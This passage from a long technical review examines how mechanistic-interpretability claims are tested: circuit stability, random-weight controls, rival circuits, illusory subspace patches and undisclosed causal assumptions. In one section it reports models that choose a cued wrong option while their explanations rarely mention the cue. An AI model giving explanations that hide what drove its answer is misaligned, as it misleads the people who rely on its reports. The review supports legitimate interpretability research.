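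Averaged over models and tasks, two of these circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.561. If each had 100 edges, they would share about 72. The overlap was higher when the researchers generated new prompts (about 0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80). This is odd because a new set of prompts also introduces sampling noise. If the new sets were about as large as the old ones, the bootstrap figure of 0.561 probably overstates how much the circuits would vary in practice.

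Méloux and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences in each edge's effect between prompts. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the average. But averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error in the mean to about 10% if the standard deviation equalled the average. Much of the instability may therefore come from the final step, where the search includes or excludes each edge, since a small change in score can reverse the decision for edges near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues note that a core set of edges could stay the same while the others change, since the Jaccard index counts every edge equally.

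The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In one Llama model, a greater-than circuit had 28 edges under one configuration and 10 under another, which changed how the method combined scores across prompts and what it used as a replacement value. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

Some of this instability was in circuits that barely worked. In the same model, the IOI circuits in this comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full network on at least 69% of prompts. A search that hasn't found a working circuit is unlikely to settle on a stable one, so these cases are weaker evidence about searches that succeed.

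Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that overlap if they shared about 89 edges. Meeting this threshold would show that the result doesn't depend on a few prompts, but the circuit could still be wrong, since a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

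### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control that tests the discovery method instead of the circuit. A researcher applies the whole procedure to a network with the same architecture but random weights, in which training has produced no mechanism. The paper calls a convincing explanation of such a network a "dead salmon". It cites an exhaustive search of toy models that found circuit explanations for random networks.

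Comparing the trained network with randomised ones can give a *p*-value. Suppose the researcher runs the same search on the trained network and on 20 randomised ones, keeping circuits of the same size. If the trained network's circuit is the most faithful of the 21, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Unlike Shi and colleagues' random circuits, this control matches the amount of searching. A circuit selected by searching over thousands of edges should be more faithful than unselected circuits, but here the circuits from the randomised networks were also selected by a search.

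A random network can't do IOI, so its logit difference is close to zero and the share of it that a circuit recovers is meaningless. The researcher would instead have to measure how well each circuit reproduces the output of its own network, for instance with KL divergence. Even then, beating random networks is "a low bar", as the paper says. Trained and random networks differ in many ways, any of which could make a circuit do better in the trained one.

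Some of the paper's other controls change less, such as randomising a single block of the trained network, shuffling the correct answers, or using an earlier checkpoint from training. A checkpoint from just before the model learned IOI would be particularly useful because it already handles ordinary grammar. If the search found an equally small and faithful circuit there, the method would be responding to something other than IOI.

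### What a control circuit has to match

A fair control shares every property of the candidate that could produce a good result even if the hypothesis were false. For circuits, these properties include at least the following.

| Property to match | What could otherwise explain the candidate's success |
|---|---|
| Number and type of components | Removing more of the network, or MLP blocks instead of heads, does more damage |
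| Layers | Components in some layers have larger effects on any task |
| Complete paths from input to output | Scattered edges can't carry information to the output |
| General importance | The network needs these components for every task |
| Amount of searching | The best of many circuits scores well by luck |

The prompts, the ablation and the measure must also be the same for both circuits.

Random circuits matched to the candidate only by number of edges, as in Khadka's check, are an easy control to beat. One of Khadka's circuits had 628 edges, about 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. If a researcher keeps a random 2% of the edges, any given three-edge path has about an eight in a million chance of surviving intact. Such a circuit is close to an empty one, so beating it shows little more than that the candidate is connected. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building their random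 circuits from complete paths.

Khadka also ran a more demanding comparison. His agent chose from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG had ranked highest, so he compared each circuit with the same number of edges from the top of that ranking. His circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. Because EAP-IG had selected the control edges, this result is better evidence that the agent's choices added something beyond the ranking.

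Sometimes no matching control exists. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in one Gemma model consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's random control was supposed to contain the same number of MLP blocks from outside the circuit, but only about two were left. Whatever control they used instead, the extra damage from ablating the circuit can't be separated from the effect of ablating nearly every MLP block. Their specificity gap doesn't depend on this control.

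A control can also be too similar to the candidate. If two tasks use the same mechanism, ablating either circuit should hurt both, so a correct hypothesis predicts a gap of zero. The two halves of ARC probably come close to sharing a mechanism, since they have the same format and were the only pair whose neuron circuits overlapped noticeably. Li and Subramani's average for each half includes the other half, which makes both look slightly less specific than they are. A researcher who claims that a circuit is specific to addition should therefore say in advance which other tasks should be unaffected by its removal.

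## Different circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit can outperform every control even if a different circuit would do equally well. EAP-IG and RelP, for example, returned largely different circuits for the same task. A language model has too many candidate circuits to check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the equally good circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

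### Counting the circuits in a tiny network

They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible subset of neurons and connections on its own, which is equivalent to zero-ablating the rest. It kept the subsets that gave the right answer on all the validation data. Méloux and colleagues then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation was valid only if every neuron's activations split into a "0" range and a "1" range that matched its gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

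The algorithm-first search started from two Boolean formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. The criterion for a match was a perfect score on interchange interventions, and 159 mappings met it, including some for each formula.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

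These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit computing a random function of two bits would have a 1 in 16 chance of being perfect. The search also didn't require minimality, so it could count a circuit twice, once with a useless connection and once without. Méloux and colleagues reply that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network with redundant parts might contain both.

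They found the same problem in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This network is much simpler than a transformer, but it shows that rival circuits also occur outside toy tasks.

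### Two accounts that no swap can separate

A smaller invented example shows how competing circuit hypotheses can pass every intervention test. Two components, U and V, together compute XOR. U outputs the first input plus twice the second. V outputs "yes" if U's activation is between 0.5 and 2.5, and "no" otherwise.

| Inputs | U's activation | Adding account | Comparing account | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
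| 0, 0 | 0 | Total is 0 | Equal | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Total is 1 | First is larger | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 2 | Total is 1 | Second is larger | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 3 | Total is 2 | Equal | No |

One researcher claims that U adds the inputs and V checks whether the total is exactly one. Another claims that U compares the inputs and V checks whether they differ. Swapping U's activation for each of the 16 pairings of four base inputs with four source inputs always gives the right answer for the source input, as both accounts predict. Setting U to zero gives "no" on every input. Both accounts predict this too, because zero stands for a total of zero in the first and for equal inputs in the second.

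Causal scrubbing can't distinguish the two accounts either. The adding account allows swaps between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the comparing account allows swaps between (0, 0) and (1, 1). None of these swaps changes the answer, so both accounts score perfectly. But they can't both describe what U represents, since each treats as the same two inputs that the other distinguishes. U's activation differs across all four inputs, so it contains enough information for either account.

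Someone might prefer the adding account because its total never falls as U's activation rises, whereas under the comparing account the lowest and highest activations mean the same thing. That preference rests on an assumption about how networks encode information, which none of the interventions tested.

### Patching one direction inside a component

Real components output hundreds of numbers, so researchers often look for a feature in one direction, a weighted combination of those numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can succeed in a place that the network doesn't use for the task.

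For example, suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is +1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but if it were nonzero, later components would change the answer. The component's activation is (1, 0) on the base prompt and (−1, 0) on the source prompt.

- Patching the first number gives (−1, 0). The answer stays the same, because nothing uses that number.
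- Patching the second number replaces 0 with 0.
- Patching along the diagonal, the direction (1/√2, 1/√2), changes both numbers.

To patch along the diagonal, the researcher takes the difference between the two prompts' projections onto it and adds that amount of the diagonal to the base activation:

(1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, which no prompt produces, and the answer changes. Replacing the whole activation would have had no effect, but a researcher who sees only the new answer may conclude that the network stores the order of the names along the diagonal.

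Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They expect such pairs to be common inside MLP blocks. Each one in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later.

They tested this on IOI with the MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little. They used DAS to find a direction in the block along which patching reverses the signal for which name came first. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream just after the block. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

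| What they patched | Inside the MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect of patching the direction inside the MLP block depended on a part of it that nothing reads. For the residual-stream direction, removing the part that the name movers can't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as genuine and call the MLP direction an illusion. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so a successful patch inside the block is very weak evidence that training taught the block to carry the signal.

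The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues show that, over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they first object that genuine directions also fail the test for illusions. Their example, a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of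 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that direction, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

This result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction's vector from length 1 to about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector. They mention that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector, but they expect this to make the failure worse. If we restore the length to 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output is 5 again and the direction passes. The direction built to be illusory then passes too, because removing the disconnected part leaves the same vector in both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2 small, where an MLP block can affect the residual stream in 768 dimensions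 rather than one.

Their second objection is that the IOI effect is too weak to need explaining. Patching the MLP direction made the network predict the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch that lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues reply that components often share a signal, so three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer. The objection also doesn't explain the main puzzle, which is why patching the whole block had no such effect.

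The two groups disagree more deeply about what counts as part of a mechanism. Wu and colleagues point out that a network computing *x* − *x* + *x* can be said to copy its input in two different ways, and they see the toy network as an example. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden numbers would make the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one, and that the MLP block in GPT-2 small might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel. They think such a pair is unlikely, because every MLP block between two communicating components would probably need one.

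Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about whether an effect is part of the network's mechanism if it appears only when a patch separates two directions that normally cancel. The result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues if the claim is about what the intact network learned to use. Whether the direction was dormant doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

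Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-dimensional example, patching along one diagonal lowers the second number by 1, and patching along the other raises it by 1.

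DAS tends to find such parts because its training usually rewards a larger effect. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. By the same argument, the effect of the residual-stream direction in IOI is probably inflated, though the direction itself may be genuine. It removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

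### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for linear features, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require features to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under five conditions that if researchers may use any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, interchange tests can't rule out any algorithm that solves the task.

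1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some map makes the network pass every interchange intervention built from real inputs. Roughly, the second condition means that each activation identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers to each intervention. The third condition guarantees that some activation produces that answer. The map, rather than the network, then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the algorithm.

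The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and finding one from limited data could still be impossible. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on new prompts even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task, so this accuracy is not evidence that a model uses the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

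In practice, flexible maps did not fit every proposed algorithm. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

Allowing only linear maps could miss some features, since there is growing evidence that networks encode some of them non-linearly. It would also still allow the direction that Makelov and colleagues found inside the MLP block. Sutter and colleagues look to an older debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Researchers in that debate proposed checking how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how long a description it needs, but they never agreed on a solution.

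Reporting the map's complexity would have helped with IOI. An eight-layer map fitted the largest Pythia model at every stage of training, but one- and two-layer maps fitted it perfectly only later in training. A researcher could therefore find the simplest map that works and compare it with the simplest one that works for the same network with random weights.

### New prompts as a test between rivals

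New inputs can distinguish accounts that agree on all the old ones. In the example with U and V, suppose the inputs can also be 2. For (2, 0), the adding account predicts "no" because the total is 2, and the comparing account predicts "yes" because the inputs differ. U's activation is 2, so the network answers "yes", which refutes the adding account. For (0, 2), the adding account again predicts "no" and the comparing account "yes", but U's activation is 4 and the network answers "no", which refutes the comparing account.

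The IOI circuit also matched the network poorly on new prompts. Wang and colleagues had tried passages in which both names occur twice, but only on the intact network. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on such passages and on others in which "Mary" occurs three times. The last column is the circuit's logit difference divided by the network's, with an ideal value of 1.

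| Prompts | Network | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full network performed worse on the new passages, but the circuit's performance hardly dropped. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. The circuit includes the routes by which heads detect the second "John", but not the corresponding routes for the second "Mary". Mean ablation removes the routes for "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads receive a clear signal to avoid "John" and little signal that "Mary" is also repeated. In the intact network, one of these heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

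This also makes the original 87% faithfulness score poor evidence that the circuit can identify the repeated name without being given its position. On ordinary IOI prompts, only the second "John" is a repeat, and the circuit's definition already specifies that position.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with Wang and colleagues' method. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The new circuits had faithfulness ratios of 0.765 and 0.778. The heads therefore seem right for all three kinds of prompt, but the original list of edges was too short. Two of the S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John" even in the intact network, which may partly explain why the network usually still answers "Mary".

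*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports a broader study, which found that circuits often transfer poorly. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person or changing active sentences to passive ones. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

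| Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred both ways. Some of these failures may come from the search rather than from different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling only the test prompts, so their estimate leaves out how much EAP-IG circuits vary with the prompts used to find them. But noise can't easily explain a trend they found in Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts that list objects in boxes and ask what one box contains. The further apart the two queried positions were, the fewer edges their circuits shared and the worse they transferred. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

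Their criterion can also miss failures because it counts only shortfalls. A circuit that overshoots, as the IOI circuit does when "Mary" occurs twice, would count as a successful transfer.

Rai and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition problems and the box prompts. The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's prompts, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as each task's own circuit. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A faithful circuit may therefore combine two mechanisms, and testing it on more prompts from the same mixture would not reveal this.

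### One mechanism or several correct accounts

Researchers have responded to non-uniqueness in two ways. Some think it defeats any claim to have found *the* mechanism. If 85 circuits are perfect, a perfect score for one of them shows only that it is one of those that work. Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out, or requiring it to pass several different kinds of test. They doubt that simplicity is enough. Faithfulness isn't a reliable way to choose between rival circuits either, because it often misranks circuits of equal size.

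The other response is that several accounts can be correct. They may describe different levels. For example, one researcher may say that U and V together compute XOR, while another says that U's activation distinguishes all four inputs. The accounts may also serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control, and they interpret Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS partly in this way.

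The adding and comparing accounts describe the same component at the same level, so we can't reconcile them by assigning them to different levels. Méloux and colleagues likewise fixed the level and the purpose in their experiments so that the explanations they counted would really conflict. For some purposes, though, either account will do. Someone who wants to stop the network from ever answering "yes" can set U to zero whichever account she believes, but she has to choose between the accounts to predict the network's answer to (2, 0).

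Méloux and colleagues compare rival circuits that pass the same tests to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical experimental predictions. Rival circuits rarely match this closely. They usually agree only on the prompts and interventions researchers have tried, so a new prompt or a different ablation may still distinguish them.

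## What a passed test supports

A researcher doesn't need a general theory of neural networks to show that an account of one attention head is wrong. Chan and colleagues used causal scrubbing to expose gaps in the standard account of induction heads. To do this, they only needed to know which activations the account treats as unimportant, not why training produces such heads.

Ablation and activation patching work best for testing narrow claims. Suppose a researcher claims that patching one late head lowers the logit difference on IOI prompts by more than patching other late heads does. She could be wrong if the prompts are unusual or the other heads are a poor comparison, but she can check for each problem separately. She can also run the same prompt twice and change only one activation between runs, which is more control than biologists usually have over a living cell.

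Most circuit hypotheses claim more than this. To infer "this head copies names" from a drop in the logit difference, a researcher has to rely on further assumptions. A surprising result may mean that one of these assumptions is wrong, rather than the hypothesis. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. For circuits, the main assumptions concern the replacement value, the prompts and the unit of analysis (the size and kind of part that counts as one component).

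The result of a test can depend on which units the researcher chooses. Li and Subramani's circuits looked specific to their tasks when the units were neurons, but hardly at all when the units were heads and MLP blocks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and a part at one level often contains a whole mechanism at the next. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This view is sensible, but it lets a researcher whose hypothesis has failed for heads justify trying again with neurons.

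### How assumptions excuse a failure

The same assumption can help a false hypothesis pass a test or protect it after it fails one.

| Assumption | How it can produce a pass | How it can excuse a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | The average preserves information that the circuit should have computed | "Zeros put the later layers into an abnormal state" |
| Prompts | Every prompt repeats the name in the position that the circuit's definition specifies | "Passages that repeat both names are a different task" |
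| Unit of analysis | A whole head carries several signals, and only an unlabelled one matters | "The mechanism is one direction inside the head" |

Some of these excuses are correct. For example, the X-Proportion circuit without its position edge fails under zero ablation for a reason unrelated to how the model handles characters. A researcher therefore can't reject every excuse, but she can ask whether each one has any evidence besides the failure it explains.

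Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adapt a test for this from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Let *E* be the original explanation, *B* the background knowledge and *H* a hypothesis that somebody adds to account for an awkward result. *H* is ad hoc if it makes the result more probable but *E* and *B* give no support for it. They measure this as

ad-hocness = P(*H*) − P(*H* | *E*, *B*)

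Suppose *H* is the claim that zeros disrupt the later layers. If the ablated heads often output values close to zero on ordinary text, then *B* counts against *H* and the score is positive. The formula is more lenient than the definition in words, since it gives a score of zero to an excuse that *E* and *B* neither support nor undermine. It also requires probabilities that nobody knows how to assign precisely, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask than for calculating a score.

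They also suggest weighing an explanation's fit against its complexity:

*hv*(*E*) = log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

Here *k* measures complexity, and an explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises its score. If both terms of the score are in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state must make the data at least 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable to avoid lowering the score. If a circuit's failures were listed as special cases, the added complexity would soon outweigh the improvement in fit.

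An excuse for a failed test can also be tested. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that the IOI circuit fails on sentences about kisses and necklaces because other components become active in romantic contexts. If so, restoring those components should repair the circuit on the romantic sentences but make little difference on the others. If restoring them helps equally on all sentences, the explanation has failed its test.

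### "Validation is not identification"

Researchers could make such excuses harder by stating their assumptions before they see the results. In May 2026, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu reported an audit of whether they do, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before the evidence can single out one causal explanation. For activation patching, they list three:

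- The proposed components account for every causal pathway.
- The patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway.
- The measure captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The slogan "Validation is not identification" means that a faithfulness score measures the effect of an intervention but doesn't give researchers a reason to attribute that effect to the proposed mechanism rather than another.

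The first ten papers reviewed were chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The other two, which distinguished the score from the causal claim, were critiques of interpretability methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

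One person coded all ten papers, and some of the decisions look doubtful. For example, the audit records no test of assumptions for Wang and colleagues' IOI study, but that study's completeness search directly tests the assumption that the circuit accounts for every pathway, and it found gaps.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again, no paper counted as having a dedicated section. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The coders agreed moderately on that question (a Cohen's κ of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (a κ of 0.26).

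The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They could hardly have found a section in the main text, so the result of 0 out of 30 was almost guaranteed whether or not such sections exist. By Mayo's standard, that result is "bad evidence, no test". The result for the first ten papers is better evidence, because that coder searched the main text, but a purposive sample of ten can't show how common the practice is.

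Lin and Liu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, number their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it were false. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. A useful one would commit the author to a prediction, such as which ablations the circuit should fail.

### Necessity and uniqueness

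In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues made the related argument that evidence from one level of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy does not by itself justify a claim at a higher level. The lowest level covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, such as what the network would have answered on the same prompt if one head had been missing.

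Patching belongs to the middle level. It can show that changing a set of components *S* changes the output on average. Researchers often describe this as finding *the* mechanism, which implies that the behaviour needs *S* and that nothing else could produce it. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching establishes neither. A researcher would have to specify what stays fixed when *S* is missing to show that *S* is necessary, and define a class of possible mechanisms and rule out the others to show that it is unique.

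Their point about necessity needs some qualification for neural networks. A researcher can ablate the name movers in a particular way, rerun the same prompt and observe the result, but she must still choose what to hold fixed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers did about three times as much damage when the backup heads could not respond. Both results correctly measure how much the network needs the name movers.

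Uniqueness is harder to establish, because even a thousand successful patches of *S* would not rule out another set that works equally well. One XOR network, for example, had 85 perfect circuits. A claim to have found *a* sufficient circuit doesn't require ruling out others.

Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 papers. In roughly half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so the finding is weaker than it may sound.

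### Changing only the variable under test

Ideally, a control would match the experiment in everything except the variable that the claim is about. In the preprint *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Eftekharizadeh considers this impossible and proposes an approximation called variable-specific falsification. The researcher matches the control to the experiment as closely as she can, removes the identity of the variable, and then measures and reports any remaining differences. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control's effect counts as evidence.

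Eftekharizadeh applied this to models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue. He wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses it.

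In one experiment, activations from the run that produced the answer were copied into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the experiment's measure by 0.194, but activations from a run with a cue naming a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named, so the first shift does not by itself show that the cue's influence carried over.

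In another, he found a direction in Llama-3.2-3B from which he could recover the named option almost perfectly. Erasing it had a small but clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of erasing a random direction matched to the spread of the model's activations. He then scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue named and fitted a direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control would have counted the experiment as a success.

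The same idea could test whether a name mover head copies names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the head's activation with one from an unrelated sentence lowers the logit difference by 2.5 when the two sentences have different correct names, and by 0.4 when they have the same one. Only the extra drop of 2.1 is evidence that the head carries the name.

A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other. Eftekharizadeh reports the size difference and doesn't treat the pass as clean evidence. In this design, changing the option the cue names also changes whether the cue agrees with the answer under discussion, so even a clean pass would not have distinguished between the two.

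He also counts abandoned methods as part of a search. If five independent methods each have a 5% chance of passing when the hypothesis is false, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. He therefore fixed each method before looking at the test data, analysed those data once per model and reported the methods he had dropped. He also says that a success after a series of abandoned failures is not evidence. That seems too strict, since a researcher who reports all five attempts can correct for them, for example by testing each at a 1% threshold.

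Under his rules, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established". This is right for his question, because the explanation could use the cue through an untested pathway. But it also means that no experiment of this kind could count against the claim. Circuit hypotheses can avoid this problem by naming the heads, the edges and the expected effect. An experiment can then show that the hypothesis is false, and its author should accept that result.

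### Explanatory virtues

The tests described so far evaluate one hypothesis at a time, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between two explanations. They were partly motivated by two studies that proposed inconsistent but apparently valid mechanisms for the same model. They draw on four philosophical accounts of explanation to list virtues that they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They consider the most important virtues to be simplicity, being hard to vary, and success on new data.

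By these standards, circuit research does well on accuracy and on making claims that experiments can refute. It does badly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit for one task and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure one form of unification by comparing the joint probability that an explanation gives to several results with the product of their separate probabilities. If an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is 1/2, while the product is 1/4. Induction heads are unifying in this sense, because researchers have found them at work in many tasks.

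The hypothesis that the same attention heads do the same job in ten tasks has ten chances to fail, more than a test of a single circuit would give it. Judging explanations on simplicity as well as accuracy rules out a complete record of the network's computation, which would pass every test of accuracy but be useless as an explanation.

Simplicity is hard to measure, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit. The IOI circuit has 26 parts if we count heads and seven if we count classes of head, so this comparison also depends on the unit of analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

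An explanation with explanatory virtues can still be false. The adding account of components U and V seemed more natural until a new input refuted it. Explanatory virtues are a good guide to which hypothesis to test next, and they may be all we have when no available experiment can distinguish two rivals, but they don't replace an experiment that can.

### Does success in use test the mechanism?

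Other researchers judge explanations by what people can do with them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three uses: repairing known faults, detecting faulty reasoning behind acceptable answers, and predicting failures before they happen. This standard is appealing because a circuit diagram that never helps anyone predict or change a model's behaviour is hard to distinguish from a merely plausible explanation.

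Success in use depends less on the mechanism than it seems to, as one example shows. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the model's invented training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a harmful bias, only if the neuron represents "doctor".

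Suppose an engineer suppresses the neuron and the masculine form disappears. This repair would work under either reading, so its success doesn't show which one is right. To tell them apart, the engineer could test a sentence about a male nurse. Hase and colleagues found a real case of the same problem when they were able to edit a fact at almost any layer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose measuring usefulness directly:

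explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

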